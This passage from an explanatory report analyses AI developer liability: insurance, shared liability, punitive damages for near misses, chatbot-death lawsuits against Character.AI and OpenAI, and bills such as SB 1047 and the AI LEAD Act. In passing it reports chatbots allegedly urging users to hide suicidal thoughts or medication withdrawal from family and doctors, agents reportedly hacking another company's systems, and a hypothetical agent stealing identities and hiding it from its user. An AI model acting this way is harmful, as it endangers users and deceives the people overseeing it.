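The method for dividing the bill also needs improvement. Friedman would charge riskier developers more, estimating risk from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These reflect a developer's size rather than its care, so a developer that cancelled half its safety tests would owe the same share. If the formula included audit results, a developer that cut back on safety would owe more for its rivals' accidents, and L would rise.

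Making rivals share the damages could also create moral hazard. If rivals started paying once damages passed $50 billion, the careless developer's L would fall from 1 to 0.25. Friedman therefore prefers that rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. But a developer might then have to fail even if it was close to an important safety discovery, or if its collapse would send staff and technology to less careful competitors. For such cases, Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

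None of this has any effect unless a court finds somebody liable. Friedman acknowledges that if developers rarely lose lawsuits, their rivals have little reason to fear having to pay the excess.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil would make frontier developers strictly liable. He would also let courts add punitive damages if an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that shows it could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to insure. These damages would reflect the disaster that might have happened, so the developer would pay for part of the uninsurable risk while it is still solvent.

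In the running example, the developer can pay $200 billion of a $500 billion accident. Cutting corners raises the chance of that accident by one percentage point, so the uncollectable $300 billion adds $3 billion of expected harm. Suppose that cutting corners also raises the chance of a near miss that does $100 million of damage by 20 percentage points, and that the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay for it. Punitive damages of $30 billion for the near miss would then add 0.2 × 30 × 0.5 = 3 to L, bringing it to 4 and making care the dominant strategy.

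This proposal works by raising the first term of L. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so the law can set a payment that the developer can afford. Of the three proposals, only this one changes which choice is better in this example without an insurer or an agreement between rivals.

The legal and practical obstacles are serious, however. An award of $30 billion would be 300 times the victims' loss, and the US Supreme Court has held that awards of more than nine times the loss will rarely be constitutional. A court setting the award would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been. If it thought the near miss was twice as common as it really was, it would set the award at half the right amount.

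The prospect of such an award would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so Weil's proposal needs mandatory incident reporting more than ordinary liability does. The proposal also gives nobody a claim if a developer's staff stop a dangerous system before it hurts anyone, however alarming the event was.

Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would make larger awards collectable. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurer pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. This limits moral hazard, because the developer still risks losing all its assets.

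### Whether anyone can price the risk

An insurer that cannot estimate a risk cannot set the right premium for it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose criticism Trout discusses, conclude from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will find it very hard to tell how risky a particular AI developer is.

Trout replies that insurers have priced some rare disasters well. In 1981 researchers worked out from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

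By contrast, American insurers had included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Trout argues that insurers cope with dangers they have recognised, even if they are unsure of the odds, but fail when a danger has not occurred to them. Insurers have by now thought of the possibility of an AI catastrophe, but the way it happens could still surprise them.

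The nuclear comparison also somewhat overstates how well insurance would work for AI. Inspectors can return to the same reactor every year for decades, whereas a developer may replace its leading model within months. The nuclear insurance pool has barely raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation, so its good record comes from insuring a small part of the possible damage.

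As a fallback, Trout suggests that insurers can base premiums on rough measures, such as the size of a company's operations. This would make it more expensive to deploy AI widely, which may be useful if competition leads companies to deploy too much. But it would not raise L, because a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would pay the same premium.

An insurer can influence how much care its clients take, even if it can't price the risk exactly, by making safeguards a condition of cover. Cyber insurers, for example, require clients to use two-factor authentication for staff logins. This is the more promising reply, but it works only for safeguards already known to be effective, and researchers are still trying to find out which safeguards work for the most advanced models.

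### Large firms and collusion

Compulsory insurance tends to favour large companies. At an annual premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which a large technology company could easily afford and a start-up might not. The Texas rule drove out small producers, but this was partly a benefit because the larger producers that replaced them had better environmental records. There is no comparable evidence that large AI developers are safer than small ones.

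Legislators can adjust the insurance burden. Price-Anderson exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the shared layer and treats some plants with several small reactors as a single reactor. Trout suggests that smaller AI developers could carry less cover, and argues that forbidding the largest companies from self-insuring protects their competitors, who would otherwise struggle to find an insurer.

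These adjustments have a drawback. A small developer may be able to cause as much harm as a large one, but under shared liability the large developers would pay for most of it. They would therefore have a good reason to keep reckless newcomers out of the market, which they could also use as an excuse to exclude careful ones.

Agreements between rivals also create a risk of collusion, because companies that discuss how long to test their products can also discuss when to release them and what to charge. American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, and Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would pass this test. To remove any doubt, Friedman would add an explicit exemption to the statute. Limiting the exemption to safety standards and having a regulator attend the discussions would be safer.

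Developers might also collude to be less careful. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company by the usual practice of its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping that standard low, and might even oppose members who wanted to raise it. Strict liability removes this incentive because meeting a low standard no longer protects a developer from paying. This is a good reason to combine a mutual with strict liability, even though negligence has advantages when a firm cannot pay in full.

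### When nobody is left to collect

No insurer, rival or court can make a payment after human extinction. Trout agrees that this risk is commercially uninsurable, but argues that insurance could still reduce it. If the same failures can cause both survivable and unsurvivable disasters, an insurer that works to prevent the survivable ones will also help prevent the others.

This is plausible for general safeguards, such as a reliable way to shut a system down. It is less convincing for precautions that would matter only in the most extreme accidents, because an insurer whose losses are capped at $20 billion has no financial reason to pay for them.

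The alternative is to collect money in advance. Weil's punitive damages would do this after a near miss, and Tan's collateral before deployment. Trout has proposed that the government insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers a premium based on the risk. There would be no claims to pay after extinction, so a premium for that risk would in effect be a tax, which the government could spend on safety research. It would discourage cutting corners only if the government could tell which developers were doing so and charged them more.

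## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths and other harms

Families of people who died after confiding in chatbots are suing AI developers under ordinary American law, without new rules on insurance or collateral. Their cases give only a rough first indication of how large L is today, because the best-known case was settled and, by December 2026, no court appeared to have decided after a trial whether a developer must pay for a user's death.

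### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for creating and talking to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and historical figures. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character's technology and rehired its founders in 2024.

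Character's lawyers argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives users a right to receive what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. It allowed Garcia's claims about defective design and missing warnings to continue.

Those claims fall under product liability, which can require the maker of a defective product to pay damages even without proof that it was careless. The rule does not cover services, so it matters whether a chatbot is a product. Commentators disagree about what the Florida court decided on this question. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court classed the chatbot as a product because Garcia objected to specific design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes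 the question as still open. The difference may be small, because the court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead if Garcia's allegations were true. It could treat the app as a product for that purpose without settling the matter for trial.

In early 2026, before the trial could take place, Character and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and others brought by families in several states. The settlements left other developers without a verdict they could use to estimate their own liability.

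### What Character's bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* described Character.AI's settlements with five families as still preliminary.

Lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's failure but were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Citing press coverage of a declaration by the chief executive, it also reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing power in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, so the company would have lost money even if nobody had sued. The lawsuits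 may also have discouraged investors and employees, but the published figures do not separate that effect from the others.

At an auction in December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's app and business for $24.7 million in cash. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to the technology. Character had estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. If all $44.7 million went to creditors, it would cover 45% to 89% of those liabilities.

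The families could receive a smaller share because bankruptcy costs and any lenders with collateral are paid first, and the estimate may not include the full value of unresolved lawsuits. Other cash or an insurance policy could increase what they receive. Their recovery was still unknown in early December, when the sales needed a judge's approval. Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reported that state attorneys general opposing the sales wanted the hearing postponed by a week.

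Character also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). An order approving such a sale lets the buyer run the platform without taking on the old lawsuits, and the families have to seek payment from the sale proceeds.

This is the judgment-proof problem, but the earlier examples left out that L depends on what a firm can pay when a claim succeeds, which may be years after it cut corners. Investors valued Character at $1 billion in 2023, and three years later its main assets sold for less than a twentieth of that. Much of an AI company's value also lies in its staff, whom creditors cannot seize. Google had rehired the founders in 2024, and Disney hired most of the remaining employees shortly before the bankruptcy. Families also sued Google, which could pay in full, but many start-ups have no such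 partner.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. As Duffy reported in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide* (2025), Adam Raine's parents sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated their son's most harmful thoughts and urged him to keep them from his family. OpenAI expressed sympathy and acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions".

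In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, so they could proceed together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In October 2026, IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported three new suits, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two by people who said ChatGPT had driven them into psychosis.

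The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued later that month. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, they allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her anti-seizure medicine, advised her to hide it from her doctor and dismissed her symptoms as harmless. She died in February 2026. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said newer models were better at recognising when someone needed urgent attention.

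### What a claimant must prove

In a typical case the claimant has to show four things: a defect or a lack of care, causation, foreseeability, and a loss that the law compensates. If a claimant had an 80% chance of succeeding on each point, and the chances were independent, the chance of winning would be only about 41%. (A developer may still pay to settle a case that it would probably win.)

**Defect or lack of care.** OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT can be legally defective. It has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California cases. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that in three Florida suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company also denied that ChatGPT was a product.

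If that argument succeeds, claimants can still allege negligence, which applies to services too. A court may presume negligence if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim, which avoids a long debate about what reasonable care required. Four of the original eight claimants in California rely on this rule, accusing OpenAI of violating the state's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide. Wan's parents similarly accuse it of practising medicine without a licence.

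Even so, a developer does not owe damages merely because it could have offered something safer. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* describes a California Supreme Court ruling in favour of the drug company Gilead. Patients said that Gilead had delayed a safer HIV medicine to protect its profits from an older one. The court held that the alleged delay did not make Gilead liable for harm from the older drug, since the patients had not claimed that the drug was defective. Wan's parents will therefore probably need to show what was wrong with GPT-4o, the model she used, and not only that OpenAI had a better one.

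The claimants may have a stronger argument than Gilead's patients. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but let paying subscribers return to the old model after some complained that the new one lacked its warmth. Customers were therefore rewarding a trait that several claimants blame for the harm.

**Causation.** The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to epilepsy and found a low level of her medicine in her blood. These findings are consistent with her parents' account, but OpenAI can argue that she made her own decisions or might have had a fatal seizure anyway. Suicide cases raise a similar question about what the person would have done without the chatbot. States can often avoid this question because a consumer protection suit does not usually require proof that a product caused a particular death. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued Character, according to CBS News'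 *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

**Foreseeability.** A developer is more likely to owe damages for a kind of harm it could have anticipated. In one of the Florida State suits, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman was planning (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence matters for catastrophes because many of those people fear involve a criminal misusing a model. It is weaker if the developer had received a warning, as a claimant in a stalking case discussed below says OpenAI had.

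The law clearly compensates death and physical injury, but it may not compensate distress on its own. A federal court in New York dismissed product claims over gambling addiction because it read state law as requiring a physical injury. That reading could be an obstacle for Ashley St. Clair, who sued the developer xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images of her that users had made with its chatbot, Grok. Her suit alleges defective design and negligence, according to The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI over explicit photos*. She also alleges intentional infliction of emotional distress, which fits her injury better but requires proof of much worse conduct than carelessness.

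### Fights over where to sue

St. Clair's case also shows how a developer can make a lawsuit expensive before a court considers its merits. The Independent's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company* reported that xAI countersued in Texas the day she filed, seeking money from her for breaking a user agreement that required her to sue there. Clough's *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (2026) reported that nine months later, a Texas judge refused to dismiss the countersuit.

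The tactic failed in a proposed class action by other women, where a California judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. User agreements should also matter less after a large accident, because most victims would never have accepted one.

### AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability. Claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

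Suppose courts would otherwise have accepted the autonomy defence in one of every ten cases that claimants should win. By ruling it out, AB 316 would raise a developer's chance of having to pay from 45% to 50%, and L in the running example from 2.25 to 2.5. The effect on the current chatbot cases is probably smaller, because OpenAI's reported defences do not depend on ChatGPT's autonomy. AB 316 should matter more when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked it to do.

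### What the defendants changed

All three developers have made their products more restrictive since the first of these suits was filed, but the timing is only weak evidence that the suits caused the changes.

| Developer | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats | 2025, after Garcia sued |
| OpenAI | Published plans for helping users in crisis | August 2025, the day Raine's parents sued |
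| OpenAI | Added parental controls | After Raine's parents sued |
| OpenAI | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026, eight months before Wan's parents sued |
| xAI | Restricted Grok's editing of photos of real people | January 2026, the day before St. Clair sued |

St. Clair's suit cannot explain a restriction that xAI's sister platform X had announced the day before, amid an international outcry over such images. Wan's suit cannot explain the removal of GPT-4o either, though earlier suits had already blamed that model. OpenAI could hardly have devised its plans for users in crisis in a single day, so Raine's suit may have affected the timing of their publication more than their content.

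Garcia's suit is a more plausible cause of Character's restrictions on teenagers, but regulators were pressing the company too. 404 Media's *lobotomized character ai is showing what ai enshittification looks like* attributes the app's later filters and age checks to both regulation and poor finances. Unlike the research on mines, this evidence includes no comparison with similar companies that nobody sued.

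The lawsuits may have had more influence through legislatures. The Los Angeles Times reports that they prompted California politicians to pass chatbot safety bills, which can bind developers that have never been sued.

### How published promises and common practice set the standard

*Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, suggests that published safety frameworks and industry practice can help a court decide what a reasonable developer would have done. If a developer promised to test every model for a certain danger and then released one without testing it, a claimant could cite the promise. Courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard itself, but the developer would still have difficulty explaining to a jury why it broke its promise.

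A published promise therefore becomes more expensive to break, so rivals are more likely to believe it. But a developer can protect itself by promising little, or by describing its plans so vaguely that nobody can show it departed from them.

Relying on common practice makes L depend on what the rival does. A developer that skips a test all its rivals run looks careless, but if nobody runs the test, a claimant will find carelessness harder to prove. Suppose L is 2.5 when the rival is careful and 1 when the rival is careless. In the original payoff table, cutting corners against a careful rival is then worth 5.5, less than the 6 from being careful. Against a careless rival, cutting corners is worth 2 and being careful is worth 0. Each firm does best by matching its rival, so this is a coordination game, and it would still be one if L against a careful rival rose to 10.

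American courts, however, do not have to defer to common practice and can find an entire industry careless. In a 1932 case, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry working radios even though most tugs did not have them. To do the same for AI, a court would need confidence in its own technical judgment, which is easier to have about a cheap, proven device such as a radio than about an experimental safety test.

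Documents written for investors could also become evidence. A company that offers shares to the American public must describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out an important one. A developer that had warned investors its models might help criminals build weapons could not easily argue in court that such misuse was unforeseeable. These warnings tend to be long and general, so they would reveal less than a record of a failed test. But the threat of a suit by investors gives a company a reason to write down dangers, which it might otherwise avoid doing for fear of suits by victims.

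### Whether lawsuits discourage firms from recording risks

A case filed in April 2026 shows why a developer's lawyers might worry about safety records. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces the complaint of a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her while using ChatGPT. She alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged him for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. She also says that months later OpenAI called her report of his conduct "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing.

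If these allegations are true, OpenAI's own monitoring provided some of the best evidence against it. A developer without such a system could more easily claim that it had not known, which gives developers some reason to avoid monitoring. But the complaint is mainly about OpenAI's failure to act on the warning, and a developer that monitored nobody might also look careless. Still, each new flag creates a risk of liability unless the company also pays for enough staff to deal with it.

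OpenAI's August 2025 remark about long conversations could have a similar effect. Wan died about six months later, having exchanged more than 270,000 messages with ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death*. Her parents could cite the remark to show that OpenAI knew its safeguards might weaken, though they would have to connect it to the conversations about her medicine. Other developers may conclude that being candid after one death can help someone sue them over another.

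American evidence law partly addresses this problem. Claimants generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent earlier, so a developer can fix a fault with less legal risk. California does not extend this protection to strict product liability claims. Internal research that finds the fault has no comparably broad protection. None of the suits described here shows that a developer has stopped testing or keeping records for fear of litigation, but such a decision would leave little evidence.

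### From individual deaths to catastrophes

The suits so far are small compared with the gains from racing in the payoff table. If each of the twelve coordinated cases were worth $20 million and OpenAI had a 50% chance of paying, its expected cost would be $120 million, about a seventeenth of the $2 billion at which cutting corners would no longer be the dominant strategy.

The number of possible claimants is much larger, however. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If cutting corners gave one in a million of them a claim of the same value, the expected cost would be $7 billion. Liability for ordinary harms could therefore be a powerful incentive if claimants can prove their cases and the developer stays solvent.

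That incentive would apply to the precautions that prevent ordinary harms. A developer can reduce its risk of being sued over suicides with age checks and better responses to people in crisis, but neither would stop a model from helping to design a weapon. Longer testing before release might help prevent both kinds of harm, and claimants in the coordinated cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market. But they would have no claim against a developer for skipping a test of whether its model could help design a weapon if the omission had not yet hurt anyone.

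If appeal courts decide that a chatbot is a product and that its output is not protected speech, victims of a much larger accident would have a better chance of winning in court. But the judgment-proof problem would remain, because these rulings would not increase the amount a developer can pay.

Limits on punitive damages also keep courts from giving much weight to a near miss. If the woman in the stalking case wins, her award must stay in some proportion to what she suffered, no matter how dangerous a user flagged for "Mass Casualty Weapons" might have been to other people.

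## Bills to widen or narrow developers' liability

Lawsuits change L slowly, one ruling at a time, and mostly for kinds of harm that have already happened, whereas a legislature can change it for every developer at once. Since 2024, American legislators have proposed some bills that would make developers easier to sue and others that would protect them from suits in exchange for disclosure or an outside audit.

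### What California's SB 1047 would have required

In 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, by State Senator Scott Wiener, which combined liability with mandatory disclosure. It covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, and some costly adaptations of them. The final text required developers to take reasonable care to keep these models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

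Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted, but a developer was not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

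Before training a model, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Skipping the tests would itself have been a violation, so a developer could not have protected itself from lawsuits by declining to look for dangers.

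The bill gave the Attorney General power to sue for violations and left victims' existing rights unchanged. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Both are far below the $2 billion that a firm in the payoff table gains by cutting corners against a careful rival.

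The Attorney General could also seek ordinary and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. The bill would have affected L mainly by raising the chance that a developer had to pay, because test records, audits and incident reports would all have helped to prove a case. It also let a court collect from affiliated companies if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability. This would have let the court collect more when a thinly funded subsidiary belonged to a rich company, but not when the whole group was too poor to pay.

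A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. The developer's liability would therefore have depended partly on what its rivals did, and such a rule can sustain either careless or careful behaviour across an industry. But the comparison was not conclusive. The court could also consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, so developers would have had a weak defence if none of them had looked for dangers.

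### Amendments, opponents and the veto

An April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to receive incident reports. The final bill dropped the division and sent the reports to the Attorney General. It kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but the board's guidance was not mandatory, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. Legislators also replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the Attorney General's powers, according to a news report carried by techyes.

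At least one change made the bill stricter. Outside audits would have begun in 2026 under the final text, two years earlier than under proposed committee amendments described in an analysis by the California State Assembly. Removing a specialised division mattered more, because the Attorney General would have had to judge safety protocols without a technical agency to do the routine work.

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, Fortune (2024) reported. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it because they feared it would hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The report carried by techyes instead lists Anthropic among the critics. Anthropic may have changed its position as the bill changed, since Wiener credited the company with helping to refine it. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren,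 both members of Congress, also criticized the bill, as did the state's Chamber of Commerce.

Critics also said that the bill could harm small developers of open-source models. Its thresholds exempted most small developers, but many of them build on models that large companies publish for anyone to modify. The bill would have required these companies to take reasonable care over dangerous modifications by others, so they might have stopped publishing the models that small developers relied on.

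Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting.

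The objection about small models is partly right, because a specialised biology model could be dangerous even if it cost less than $100 million. But that is a reason to cover more models, and most of the companies in the race were above the threshold anyway. The complaint about the settings where models are used does not apply well to this bill, because its duties concerned what a model could do, wherever customers used it. A model that can help someone plan a biological attack is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window.

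Newsom did not object to liability in his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Wiener responded that the veto left powerful companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024). A year later California enacted SB 53, which requires disclosure but leaves out SB 1047's duty of care.

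### Federal bills that would make suits easier

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law, which would end OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product.

Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes a bill that would let claimants sue a developer for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express promise or, under strict liability, an unreasonably dangerous defect. A claimant alleging a defective design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Circumstantial evidence would be enough to suggest a defect if the harm was of a kind that such defects ordinarily cause. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within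 four years.

In the earlier example, a claimant with an 80% chance of succeeding on each of four points had about a 41% chance of winning. If the Act raised the chance of proving a defect to 95%, the overall chance would rise to about 49%, and L in the running example would rise from 2.05 to 2.43. The two firms would still be in a coordination game, because the claimant would still have to prove causation and foreseeability.

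The Act would also make suits cheaper by voiding user agreements that waive rights or restrict where a customer can sue. xAI relied on such an agreement when it countersued Ashley St. Clair in Texas. Another provision would let people sue over harm that happened before the law passed. This could compensate families whose cases are too old or too weak under state law, but it cannot change how careful developers were at the time.

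Businesses that use an AI system would be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, they could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. Laufer and colleagues found that safety duties that fall only on the downstream firm let the developer save money by contributing less, a problem this arrangement avoids.

The Act borrows from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Act was still a proposal in February 2026, when Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) discussed it. A month later Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a much longer draft with similar liability rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes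 To AI Liability* (2026) notes that her draft would also cover injury to reputation and psychological anguish. Claimants would not have to prove an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act as draft legislation on October 7, 2026 (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). When she released it, the AI LEAD Act had been before the Senate for a year.

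The standard of liability matters a great deal to bystanders. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities and hides this from the user, who is therefore not at fault. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims must identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. A bill that only confirmed the developer's duty of reasonable care would not help them much. Under strict liability, they would only have to prove what the agent did.

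Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that falls between these standards. Victims would have to show that the AI agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable no matter how careful it had been. The bill would most increase the developer's chance of having to pay damages for accidents in which current law may hold nobody responsible.

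After OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Without the phrase "had reason to know", a developer could escape liability by not testing whether its agent could hack. Congress had not passed the bill by November 9, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

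Murphy said that heads of AI companies could face prison. The threat of prison is one of the few deterrents that do not weaken when a company has few assets, because executives can lose their freedom even if the company cannot pay damages. But an executive who risks prison for what the company knew also has a stronger reason than any shareholder to keep bad news out of writing.

### Protection in exchange for disclosure or an audit

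Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would reduce developers' liability for AI tools used by licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. If a tool made an error, its developer would be immune and the professional would be responsible for any harm. In return, the developer would have to publish documentation on the tool's training data, limitations, known failures and safeguards. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) notes that a developer would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly or fraudulently, or failed to keep the documentation up to date.

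A doctor who reads that a tool performs badly on children can avoid using it on them. But she cannot retrain it or inspect its code, and its documentation will not list errors that nobody has found yet. Haykel cites the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Haykel thinks that with AI this is often the developer, but the RISE Act usually places liability on someone else.

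Some developers try to limit their liability by contract instead, without the disclosure. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term cannot stop an injured third party from suing the developer, but it may help the developer recover the damages from its customer.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Joining would be voluntary. In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for its own operations, for example if a model escaped during internal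 testing and defrauded people.

Suppose that cutting corners would ordinarily expose a developer to expected damages, L, of 2.5 for misuse. Once certified, the developer pays only if the auditor notices the corner-cutting and withdraws the certificate before an accident. If the chance of that is one half, L falls to 1.25 and cutting corners becomes the dominant strategy again. The auditor would have to catch four in five careless developers to keep L at 2 or above. The exception for gross negligence and the loss of customers who wanted a certified supplier would each offset some of the reduction.

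Audits can also reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt, which damages cannot do. Giving developers liability protection in exchange for audits is worthwhile if the auditors are good, and Ball expects private organisations to hire experts and adopt new technology faster than a government agency could. Developers may choose the most lenient auditor, but Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent auditor's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients. But if most of the industry used the same auditor, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose all of those companies to suits at once.

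Ball would accept a version with a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, above which a developer would lose its immunity or have only a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. If developers lost immunity entirely above the limit, this version would be considerably better at restraining a race, since a $500 billion accident would still produce the full L.

California's SB 813 began as a similar proposal. Under the May 2025 text, as Haykel describes it, the Attorney General would license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers. A certified developer sued over personal injury or property damage could use its certificate in court as an affirmative defence to defeat the claim. This defence was broader than Ball's immunity in that it could cover the developer's own failures as well as misuse by others.

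Haykel gives several reasons to doubt the 2025 scheme. The certifying organisations would depend on developers for their income, which might make them lenient. An audit could become obsolete within weeks as models improved. The Attorney General could close down a bad certifier but might lack the expertise to recognise one. The most careless developers could also stay out of the scheme. They would then remain fully exposed to lawsuits, so this last weakness matters mainly when a developer has little money to lose. California enacted a revised SB 813 in September 2026, and Haykel's criticisms apply to the earlier text.

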